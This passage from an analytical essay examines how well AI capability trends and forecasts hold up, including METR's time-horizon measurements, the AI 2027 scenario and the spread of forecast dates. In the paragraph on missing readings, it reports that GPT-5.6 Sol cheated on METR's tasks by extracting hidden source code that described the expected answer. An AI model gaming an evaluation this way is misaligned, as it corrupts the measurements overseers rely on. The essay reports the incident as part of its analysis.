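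Data from work inside companies provide a more independent check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap is expected, because real projects are messier than test tasks and the comparison used extrapolations rather than direct METR measurements. Still, two benchmark-based measures can agree with each other and both be far from what AI completes at work.

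### Two series that both rise

In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, which are series that wander up and down by chance. An ordinary regression still found a significant relationship between the two series about three-quarters of the time. Economists call this spurious regression. It happens because a random walk stays high or low for long stretches, and a few stretches that happen to coincide look like dozens of matching observations.

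When two series both climb steadily, it is even easier to mistake their correlation for cause and effect. If two unrelated quantities each follow a straight line over time with an R² of 95%, the R² between them will be about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%. So two unrelated series could fit each other at least as closely as Ho and colleagues' capability score fits the logarithm of the time horizon.

Training compute and benchmark scores have both risen for years, so their correlation is open to the same doubt. There is better evidence of a causal link here, because researchers have trained sets of models that differed mainly in size and compute, and loss fell as compute rose. But the correlation over time can't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

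Ho and colleagues nevertheless had to divide the credit between compute and better software when they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year while their training compute doubles twice a year. If each doubling is worth *a* points and a year of software progress is worth *b*, then

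*2a + b = 10*

Each doubling of compute could add 5 points and software progress nothing, or each doubling could add 1 point and software progress 8. Both explanations fit the trend perfectly. We can distinguish them only by using models that had unusually much or little compute for their date, and there are fewer of those. These models may also be unusual in other ways, for example if the developers that spend most on compute also employ the best researchers.

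The problem is worse when the second series measures harm. If reported AI incidents rose every year along with a capability index, more capable models might be the cause, but so might more users or better reporting. A standard remedy is to check whether incidents rose more in years when the index rose more, but four years of changes provide only four pairs of numbers.

### When the tests run out

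New models add less evidence if the tests can no longer distinguish between them. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. The problem was already visible in March, when Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

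Cotra, who works at METR, explains that estimates for the latest models are noisy partly because the suite has few very long tasks. The hundreds of other results can't make up for this, because under METR's formula the information a task provides about a model's time horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is greatest at 50% and close to zero when success is almost certain. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. By this formula, those 82 tasks provide about as much information as six tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success.

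As useful tasks become scarce, the analyst's choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting procedure that lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. An error that affects recent models more than earlier ones changes the slope of the trend, while one that affects all models equally does not.

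Other suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model did so well that the estimate was only a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

METR responded with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks to raise the suite's ceiling, though its full title includes the caveat that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. The exponential trend therefore continued well past the point where the old suite became unreliable.

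This is valuable evidence, though the new part of the scale may not match the old. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that there is no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising with task length in the same way beyond the existing range, which ended at about 30 hours. If it rises more slowly there, the time horizon could double quickly with only modest improvement in the models, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. A steeper rise would have the opposite effect.

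On the open-ended tasks, however, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are slow to grade and have no automatic answer key, so collecting enough results for a trend will be expensive. For now, the long record of smooth growth applies to work that a computer can check.

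### Where the comparison with shares breaks down

The statistics of overlapping data apply to any series, but traders tend to remove predictable share returns, whereas nobody profits from removing predictable progress in AI. If investors knew that a share would be worth 10% more next month, they would buy it today, and the price would rise until most of the gain had gone. For the same reason, a pattern in returns may weaken after a researcher publishes it.

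Publishing a capability trend may help sustain it. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, whose author wrote one of METR's tasks, compares the time horizon to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Chip companies came to treat Moore's law as a pace they had to match, and invested accordingly. The author believes METR's chart is having a similar effect on AI developers, whether or not they train for the tests directly.

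The trend in AI is also much larger relative to the noise than the premium on US shares. The average monthly premium is 0.108 of its standard deviation, so after four years the estimated average is typically about three-quarters of a standard error above zero, and it takes nearly 29 years to reach two. METR's growth rate since 2023 is nine or ten standard errors from zero, judging by its confidence interval. Even if that interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, a few separate years are enough to establish that capabilities have been rising quickly.

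Past measurements of AI capability are not enough to show how the trend would respond to conditions that haven't yet occurred. For example, spending on AI training has grown throughout METR's record, so the data don't show what happens to the time horizon when spending falls.

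## Have forecasts from AI capability trends held up on later data?

Welch and Goyal compared stock-market predictors with the historical average. For an index that rises every year, that baseline would be far too easy to beat, and so would a forecast of no change. A tougher baseline extends the last known trend from the latest reading, assuming growth continues at the same rate. A more elaborate forecast should be more accurate than that.

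Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. If the forecast is 2 hours and the measured horizon is 8 hours, the forecast is two doublings too low. The score is calculated like the out-of-sample R² for share returns, except that the squared errors are in doublings and the benchmark is the trend instead of the average.

### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 56 minutes in METR's later listing. The table compares two forecasts with the five models that set new records on the same tasks during the rest of 2025. One forecast continues the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other uses a doubling every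 four months, as a forecaster might have assumed given the possible speed-up in 2024.

| Model (2025) | Measured | Seven-month forecast | Four-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | 94 min | 66 min | 75 min |
| Grok 4 (July) | 109 min | 87 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 (August) | 138 min | 95 min | 142 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 173 min | 134 min | 258 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 289 min | 136 min | 265 min |

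The seven-month forecast was too low every time, by between a third of a doubling and slightly more than one doubling. It still did far better than a forecast of no change, scoring 83% against it. The four-month forecast did better still, scoring 76% against the seven-month one. METR's trend was therefore right about the direction and the roughly exponential shape of growth, but its rate was too slow.

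No single model could have shown this in 2025, because the 95% confidence interval for each of the five included the seven-month forecast. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. The first clear miss was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its estimate was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours, while the seven-month trend predicted about three hours. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so that level arrived nearly 14 months early on a 25-month forecast.

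In November 2026, Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete working-week tasks. If those tasks take about 40 hours, the seven-month trend, which implied about 8 hours, was too low by more than two doublings. The four-month trend implied 37 hours, but the close match is partly luck, because 40 hours is a round number and comes from METR's new, longer tasks.

METR's forecast that the time horizon would reach one month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031 also looks too late. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, more than a year before that window opens. The same paper made a looser prediction that has done better. It predicted that in under a decade AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten.

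Forecasts are harder to score when the test used to measure capability changes. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the seven-month forecast's error for that model grew from half a doubling to a whole one, although neither the forecast nor the model had changed.

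Some later readings are missing. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. On one task the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its public record to May also lacks readings for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, because METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. If the missing models are unusually capable, a forecaster who relies on the published ones will underestimate growth.

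### A forecast that lasted a month

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra later explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set the median higher than the trend because growth might have sped up.

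Within weeks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was already halfway to the forecast's median. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra decided that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The original forecast was closer to the November figure of about 40 hours. Its median was about 0.7 doublings too low, while the revised guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The November figure fell at the original forecast's 80th percentile, a level that one outcome in five should reach or exceed. The year isn't over, and developers have released newer models than GPT-6 Astra, so the final figure may be higher. But Cotra seems to have reacted too strongly to one very uncertain measurement.

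It is harder to say how the simple rival did, because METR's January update offered three versions of the last known trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5.3 hours, they give these forecasts for late November 2026:

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 90 hours |

The middle one came very close and beat both of Cotra's forecasts, but nobody could have known that in January. A longer record gives a steadier estimate of the growth rate but includes years that may no longer be relevant, while a shorter one may contain too few models. Anyone who scores a forecast against "the trend" therefore has to choose the starting year beforehand.

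Another reason Cotra expected fast growth is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can share a month of software work, but they can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and hand out the pieces of a much larger project. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a similar jump in what any one agent can do. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Up to November, the horizon doubled steadily every 3.6 months, with no sign of such a jump.

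### Eight curves on four measures

These comparisons use a few models and one measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, *y = a + bt*, which plays the part of the simple rival. Most of the others allowed progress to speed up. A quadratic adds a term in *t*², and a hyperbola,

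*y = a + b/(t₀ − t)*

rises without limit as the date approaches *t₀*. One candidate used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models.

The researchers refitted each curve with every new observation, as in the tests on share returns, and for the ECI they started with data up to June 2024. They scored the curves mainly by their typical prediction error over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance.

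The single straight line did not fit best on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI found the same result under several ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress.

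WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for its restricted conditions. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, which developers have prioritized in training. The test could also easily have missed a change in WeirdML V2, because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

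This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to draw a separate trend line for reasoning models. Epoch AI also chose its candidates after seeing what happened. Lettau and Ludvigson's consumption measure had benefited from hindsight in a similar way.

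The six-month windows also overlap, so a single surprising release affects several consecutive scores. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate, which is necessary for forecasting dates.

### A plateau that didn't come

Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, had read METR's record in the opposite way. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

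*h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))*

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where *h* is half of γ. They estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025, using 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. By this estimate, growth had already begun to slow.

The sigmoid fitted past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% contributes a squared error of about 1,200, while a tenfold mistake on GPT-2, giving it a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two, contributes less than 0.1. A curve can therefore have a low squared error in minutes by matching the last few models. Ge and colleagues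 acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested every curve only in-sample.

Their curve still implies a path that can be checked against later models. METR measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109. A curve that fits well must pass through roughly 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling must be between three and four hours. When the paper came out in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling, at nearly five hours, but the paper's sample ended one model before it. METR published its result for Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the paper, and even the bottom of that model's interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

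Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of its basic capability and its reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In this model, basic capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of about five hours for that July. Opus 4.6 had already passed five hours in February 2026, and the horizon kept growing after July.

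These failures don't refute the argument behind the model. Ge and colleagues argued that exponential growth continues only if a new breakthrough arrives before the gains from the last one run out, and they considered continued growth plausible. METR objected to the curve, pointing out that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This objection would apply equally to a sigmoid with a distant ceiling.

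### Forecasters and their scorecards

People who forecast AI progress usually combine trends with judgement, and some have graded the resulting forecasts. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events and also quotes results from a survey of forecasters about 2025. SWE-bench Verified, which appears twice in the table, is a benchmark of software engineering problems.

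| Forecast | Source | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Survey | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies | Survey | about half the actual figure | |

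Both forecasts of the benchmark score were too high. The best score when the scenario came out was 72%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the first forecast missed by 10.5. Forecasters underestimated revenue in the same year, which suggests that benchmark scores and commercial value are only loosely linked, at least over a few months.

Earlier forecasts of benchmark progress had also been too low. In 2022 Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, admitted that he and the wider forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

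Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across the scenario's quantitative predictions, real progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. By August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

The averages combine very different results. The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own estimate, the speed-up AI gives to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The 65% figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are easier to measure but less relevant to the scenario's central claim. A defender of *AI 2027* replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

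Even the time horizon forecast is hard to grade, because the result depends on which path counts as the forecast. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the scenario's forecasting model, which makes the forecast look almost perfect. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the group's published graph, which contained an error, and against that path the forecast looks much too fast.

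### Moving dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI developers, using three milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is one the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

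Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most prominent forecaster, has given a series of median dates for different milestones. Only dates for the same milestone can be compared.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 |
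| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | during 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later throughout 2025, for reasons given in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In February, Kokotajlo accepted an argument about the gaps that would remain between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. By November, progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's median for AGI also moved from 2031 to 2035, partly because the group corrected its model and then built a new one.

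The forecast dates had been moving later, but they then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier than three months before, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By then, METR had published its faster trend and its 12-hour time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method but hardly changed their dates. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon had been a poor basis for a date. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and even a perfect forecast of METR's trend would not have answered that question.

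They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess over 1 at five months, and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. The inputs are very uncertain. An internal Anthropic survey in April had given an uplift of 4, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04.

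All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. They said they had mostly chosen the inputs without looking at the results first, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before settling on some of the numbers. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

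Less than three months later, the group's forecast changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

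So if METR's estimate is right, the model was badly wrong about the first important quantity that anyone checked. But the estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, and a figure at the lower end would have been much less surprising under the model.

The forecast was wrong in two ways. It got the trend wrong, because recent progress was faster than the historical rate. Extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line, with no further help from automation, was enough to put a Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027. It also got the effect of capability on research speed wrong. Lifland and colleagues inferred that each additional ECI point had recently been speeding up research more than earlier points had, which even a perfect forecast of the ECI would have missed. They looked for the cause in their model's structure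 and settings but reached no firm conclusion.

After the correction, the forecasters' methods still gave dates for the same milestone that were more than a year apart. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating the speed-up that AI company staff report. In the same month, they got a median of February 2027 from the full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also complained that many people were correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. More generally, if a forecaster uses all the available evidence, the next revision should be as likely to move a date later as earlier. Kokotajlo's revisions went later several times in a row in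 2025, then earlier several times in a row in 2026. Such runs can happen by chance, but slow adjustment to new evidence would also produce them.

None of these milestone dates can be scored yet. Scoring may stay difficult because, since August, the group has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments slow development, a milestone that arrives late won't show that the forecast was wrong.

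## How does a small error in a trend become a large error in a date?

In 2026, forecasters shifted their predicted dates for automated AI research by a year or more at a time. One reason is that a modest change in a growth rate can move a distant date a long way.

If an indicator follows a straight line, the wait until it reaches a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the drift:

*T = a/μ*

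For the ECI, the distance *a* is in points. Time horizons grow exponentially, so for them *a* is the number of doublings remaining, log₂(threshold / present time horizon), and μ is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/μ, so the wait is *a* multiplied by the doubling time.

Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours, roughly the limit of METR's old task suite. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away. A much more distant threshold, used in forecasts of the Automated Coder, is 125 work-years, or about 250,000 hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold if the horizon doubled every four months, which is close to the recent pace, or every seven months, METR's original estimate.

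| Threshold | Distance | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.4 doublings | 13.5 months | 24 months | 10 months |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 doublings | 56 months | 98 months | 42 months |

If the doubling time is 10% longer than expected, the wait for any threshold is also 10% longer. At four months per doubling, that adds 1.4 months to the wait for the nearer threshold and 5.6 months for the farther one. A drift below expected lengthens the wait by more than a drift above expected by the same amount shortens it. A drift 10% below expected lengthens the wait by 11%, and half the expected drift doubles it.

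METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, puts one work-month 12 to 18 months away and 125 work-years 49 to 74 months away. The rate may also be changing. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Progress that takes 24 months at the historical rate would take 18 months at the bottom of that range and 8 at the top.

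The disagreement between the dates shrinks as the threshold gets closer, mainly because there is less time left. Faisal reported a working week (about 40 hours) for the best models in November. One work-month is only 2.1 doublings from there, so the two doubling times in the table give dates six months apart instead of ten.

### Errors in the starting point

An error in the estimate of the present time horizon shifts the forecast date by the same number of months, however far away the threshold is. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the limits of its measure that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for recent models. A factor of two is one doubling, which takes four months at the recent pace. According to the note, the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could have been 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of about three and a half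 months in the date.

At four months per doubling, the 2.3-fold error in time horizons that ErnestScribbler considered shifts the forecast date by 4.8 months. An error of up to 10% in the doubling time shifts it by at most 1.4 months for a threshold of one work-month, but by up to 5.6 months for 125 work-years. The error in the starting point therefore matters more until the threshold is about 12 doublings away, after which the error in the growth rate matters more.

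Some corrections to the starting point would make the date earlier. ErnestScribbler estimated that counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise AI time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks would count as longer. If the doubling time stayed the same, the trend would reach any later threshold one and a half to two months sooner.

### Good and bad luck along the way

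Even someone who knew the drift exactly couldn't name the date if progress varied from month to month. Suppose each month's progress is μ plus an independent surprise with a standard deviation of σ doublings. After *T* months the surprises add up to about σ√*T* doublings in one direction or the other. Dividing by μ turns this into months, σ√*T*/μ. Squaring it and replacing *T* with *a*/μ gives the variance of the waiting time:

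*mean = a/μ*

*variance = aσ²/μ³*

Suppose the drift is 0.25 doublings a month and σ is also 0.25, so a typical surprise is as large as an average month's progress. The standard deviation of the wait is then 3.7 months for the one-work-month threshold and 7.5 months for the 125-work-year threshold. The second threshold is about four times as far away, but the standard deviation only doubles because good and bad months partly cancel.

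The waiting time follows what statisticians call an inverse Gaussian distribution, which has a longer tail on the late side. For this example it gives:

| Wait in months | One work-month | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of crossing by | 9.3 | 46.5 |
| 50% chance of crossing by | 13.1 | 55.2 |
| Average | 13.5 | 55.7 |
| 90% chance of crossing by | 18.4 | 65.5 |

Crossing dates are skewed late because a run of slow months prolongs the wait and leaves time for more slow months, while a run of fast months soon ends it. For the nearer threshold, the crossing has about a 10% chance of coming at least five months later than average and a 6% chance of coming at least five months earlier.

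In practice, forecasters must also estimate the drift from a short record. With *N* months of data, the standard error of the drift is σ/√*N*, which makes the error in the wait about *T*σ/(μ√*N*). Luck contributes an error of σ√*T*/μ. The two errors are equal when the wait is as long as the record (*T* = *N*). With four years of data in the example above, the uncertain drift adds an error of about 2 months for one work-month, less than the 3.7 months from luck. For 125 work-years it adds 8 months, slightly more than the 7.5 from luck. If progress does wander in this way, error in the estimated trend matters more than luck when the wait is longer than the record.

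Uncertainty about the drift also makes the late tail longer. If the drift is between 0.15 and 0.35 doublings a month, with a central estimate of 0.25, the wait to reach one work-month is between 10 and 23 months, with a central estimate of 13.5. The range of drifts is symmetrical, but the latest date is nine months after the central one, while the earliest is only four months before it. If the drift could be close to zero, the crossing could be arbitrarily late.

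The forecasts Lifland and colleagues published in August show the same pattern. Each forecaster gave dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of an Automated Coder, provided AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
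| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters almost agree on the early date but differ by forty years on the late one. An average date would mean little, because it depends heavily on unlikely late dates. If Lifland assigned even a 10% chance to dates around 2100, they would add about seven years to the average wait without changing the 10% or 50% date. The forecasts' late tails are much longer than luck alone would produce because the forecasters also allow for slower growth and for a threshold that may be harder to reach than expected.

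### Curves that agree about the past

The examples so far assume that the trend is a straight line. A slight bend changes a near date little but a distant one a lot. Suppose the drift starts at 0.25 doublings a month and rises by 0.005 every month. The bend adds about 0.36 doublings in the first year. Luck as large as in the earlier example typically moves the time horizon by 0.87 doublings over a year, so nobody could be sure that the bend was there. The table shows the wait from 16 hours with this bend, with no bend, and with a bend of the same size in the other direction.

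| Drift | One work-month | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly | 12 months | 40 months |
| Stays constant | 13.5 months | 56 months |
| Falls slowly | 16 months | never |

In the last case, growth stops after 50 months, when the time horizon is about seven work-months.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tested this on METR's data. It scored the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tasks in much the same way as the ECI. A task's difficulty depended on how long it takes people, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

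Moss then modeled ability over time with four different curves, fitting each to results for models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. With a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, and the power law can accelerate or slow down, though acceleration fit the data better here. The saturating curve levels off.

All four curves fitted about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). But the curves gave very different dates for the 50% time horizon to reach the two thresholds. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which should contain the true date with 95% probability if the curve and the other assumptions are right.

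| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight and quadratic curves reach the nearer threshold 10 months apart and the farther one 31 months apart. Each interval measures the uncertainty within one curve and leaves out the choice between curves, so a forecaster who reports only one interval will seem too sure. Moss warned that the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. Moss tried a fifth curve, which rises to infinity on a particular date, but the estimate of that date only reproduced Moss's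 starting assumption.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the early years. The researcher expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. The objection is reasonable, since a longer record should help to distinguish a line from a bend. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and they still scored about the same, but growth sped up so abruptly around 2024 that no single smooth curve followed it closely. Moss preferred to forecast from the recent data, which is defensible but leaves less evidence about the trend's shape.

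Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, tried replacing the single straight line with two that meet at a bend. The bend fitted best in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. A method that weights models by how well they predict gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the single straight line most of the rest. Korenblit called this a lean rather than a clear win, because the two fitted almost equally well.

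METR defends the exponential because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. With slightly later data and a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gave the exponential 55% of the statistical support and the hyperbola 45%. The author warned that such results changed a lot depending on which early models the analysis included.

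The data barely distinguish the curves, so a forecaster's prior beliefs largely determine the predicted date. Lifland and colleagues similarly complained that people can reach vastly different predictions from the time horizon if they disagree about whether its growth will accelerate.

### When the threshold itself is uncertain

The distance *a* also depends on where the threshold is, and there is no agreed time horizon at which AI becomes dangerous. On a straight trend, moving the threshold by a given factor shifts the date by

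*log₂(factor) × doubling time*

This formula supports an important argument for date forecasts, because even a tenfold error in the threshold is only 3.3 doublings. That error shifts the date by just over 13 months if the doubling time is four months, and by 23 months if it is seven. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and growth before 2024 at about threefold. At those rates, a tenfold disagreement about the threshold now shifts the date by about one year, down from about two. People who argue about whether the dangerous level is a week or ten weeks of work may therefore be closer on the date than they think.

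Fast growth reduces the effect of luck as well, since the variance of the wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift. With σ still at 0.25, the wait for one work-month has a standard deviation of 8.5 months at a seven-month doubling time and 3.7 months at a four-month one. Progress might also become more erratic as it speeds up, which would make this reduction smaller.

A dispute about what counts as 80% success is a good test of the argument. Moss distinguished two meanings. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The second is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random. The second length is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a 26-fold difference.

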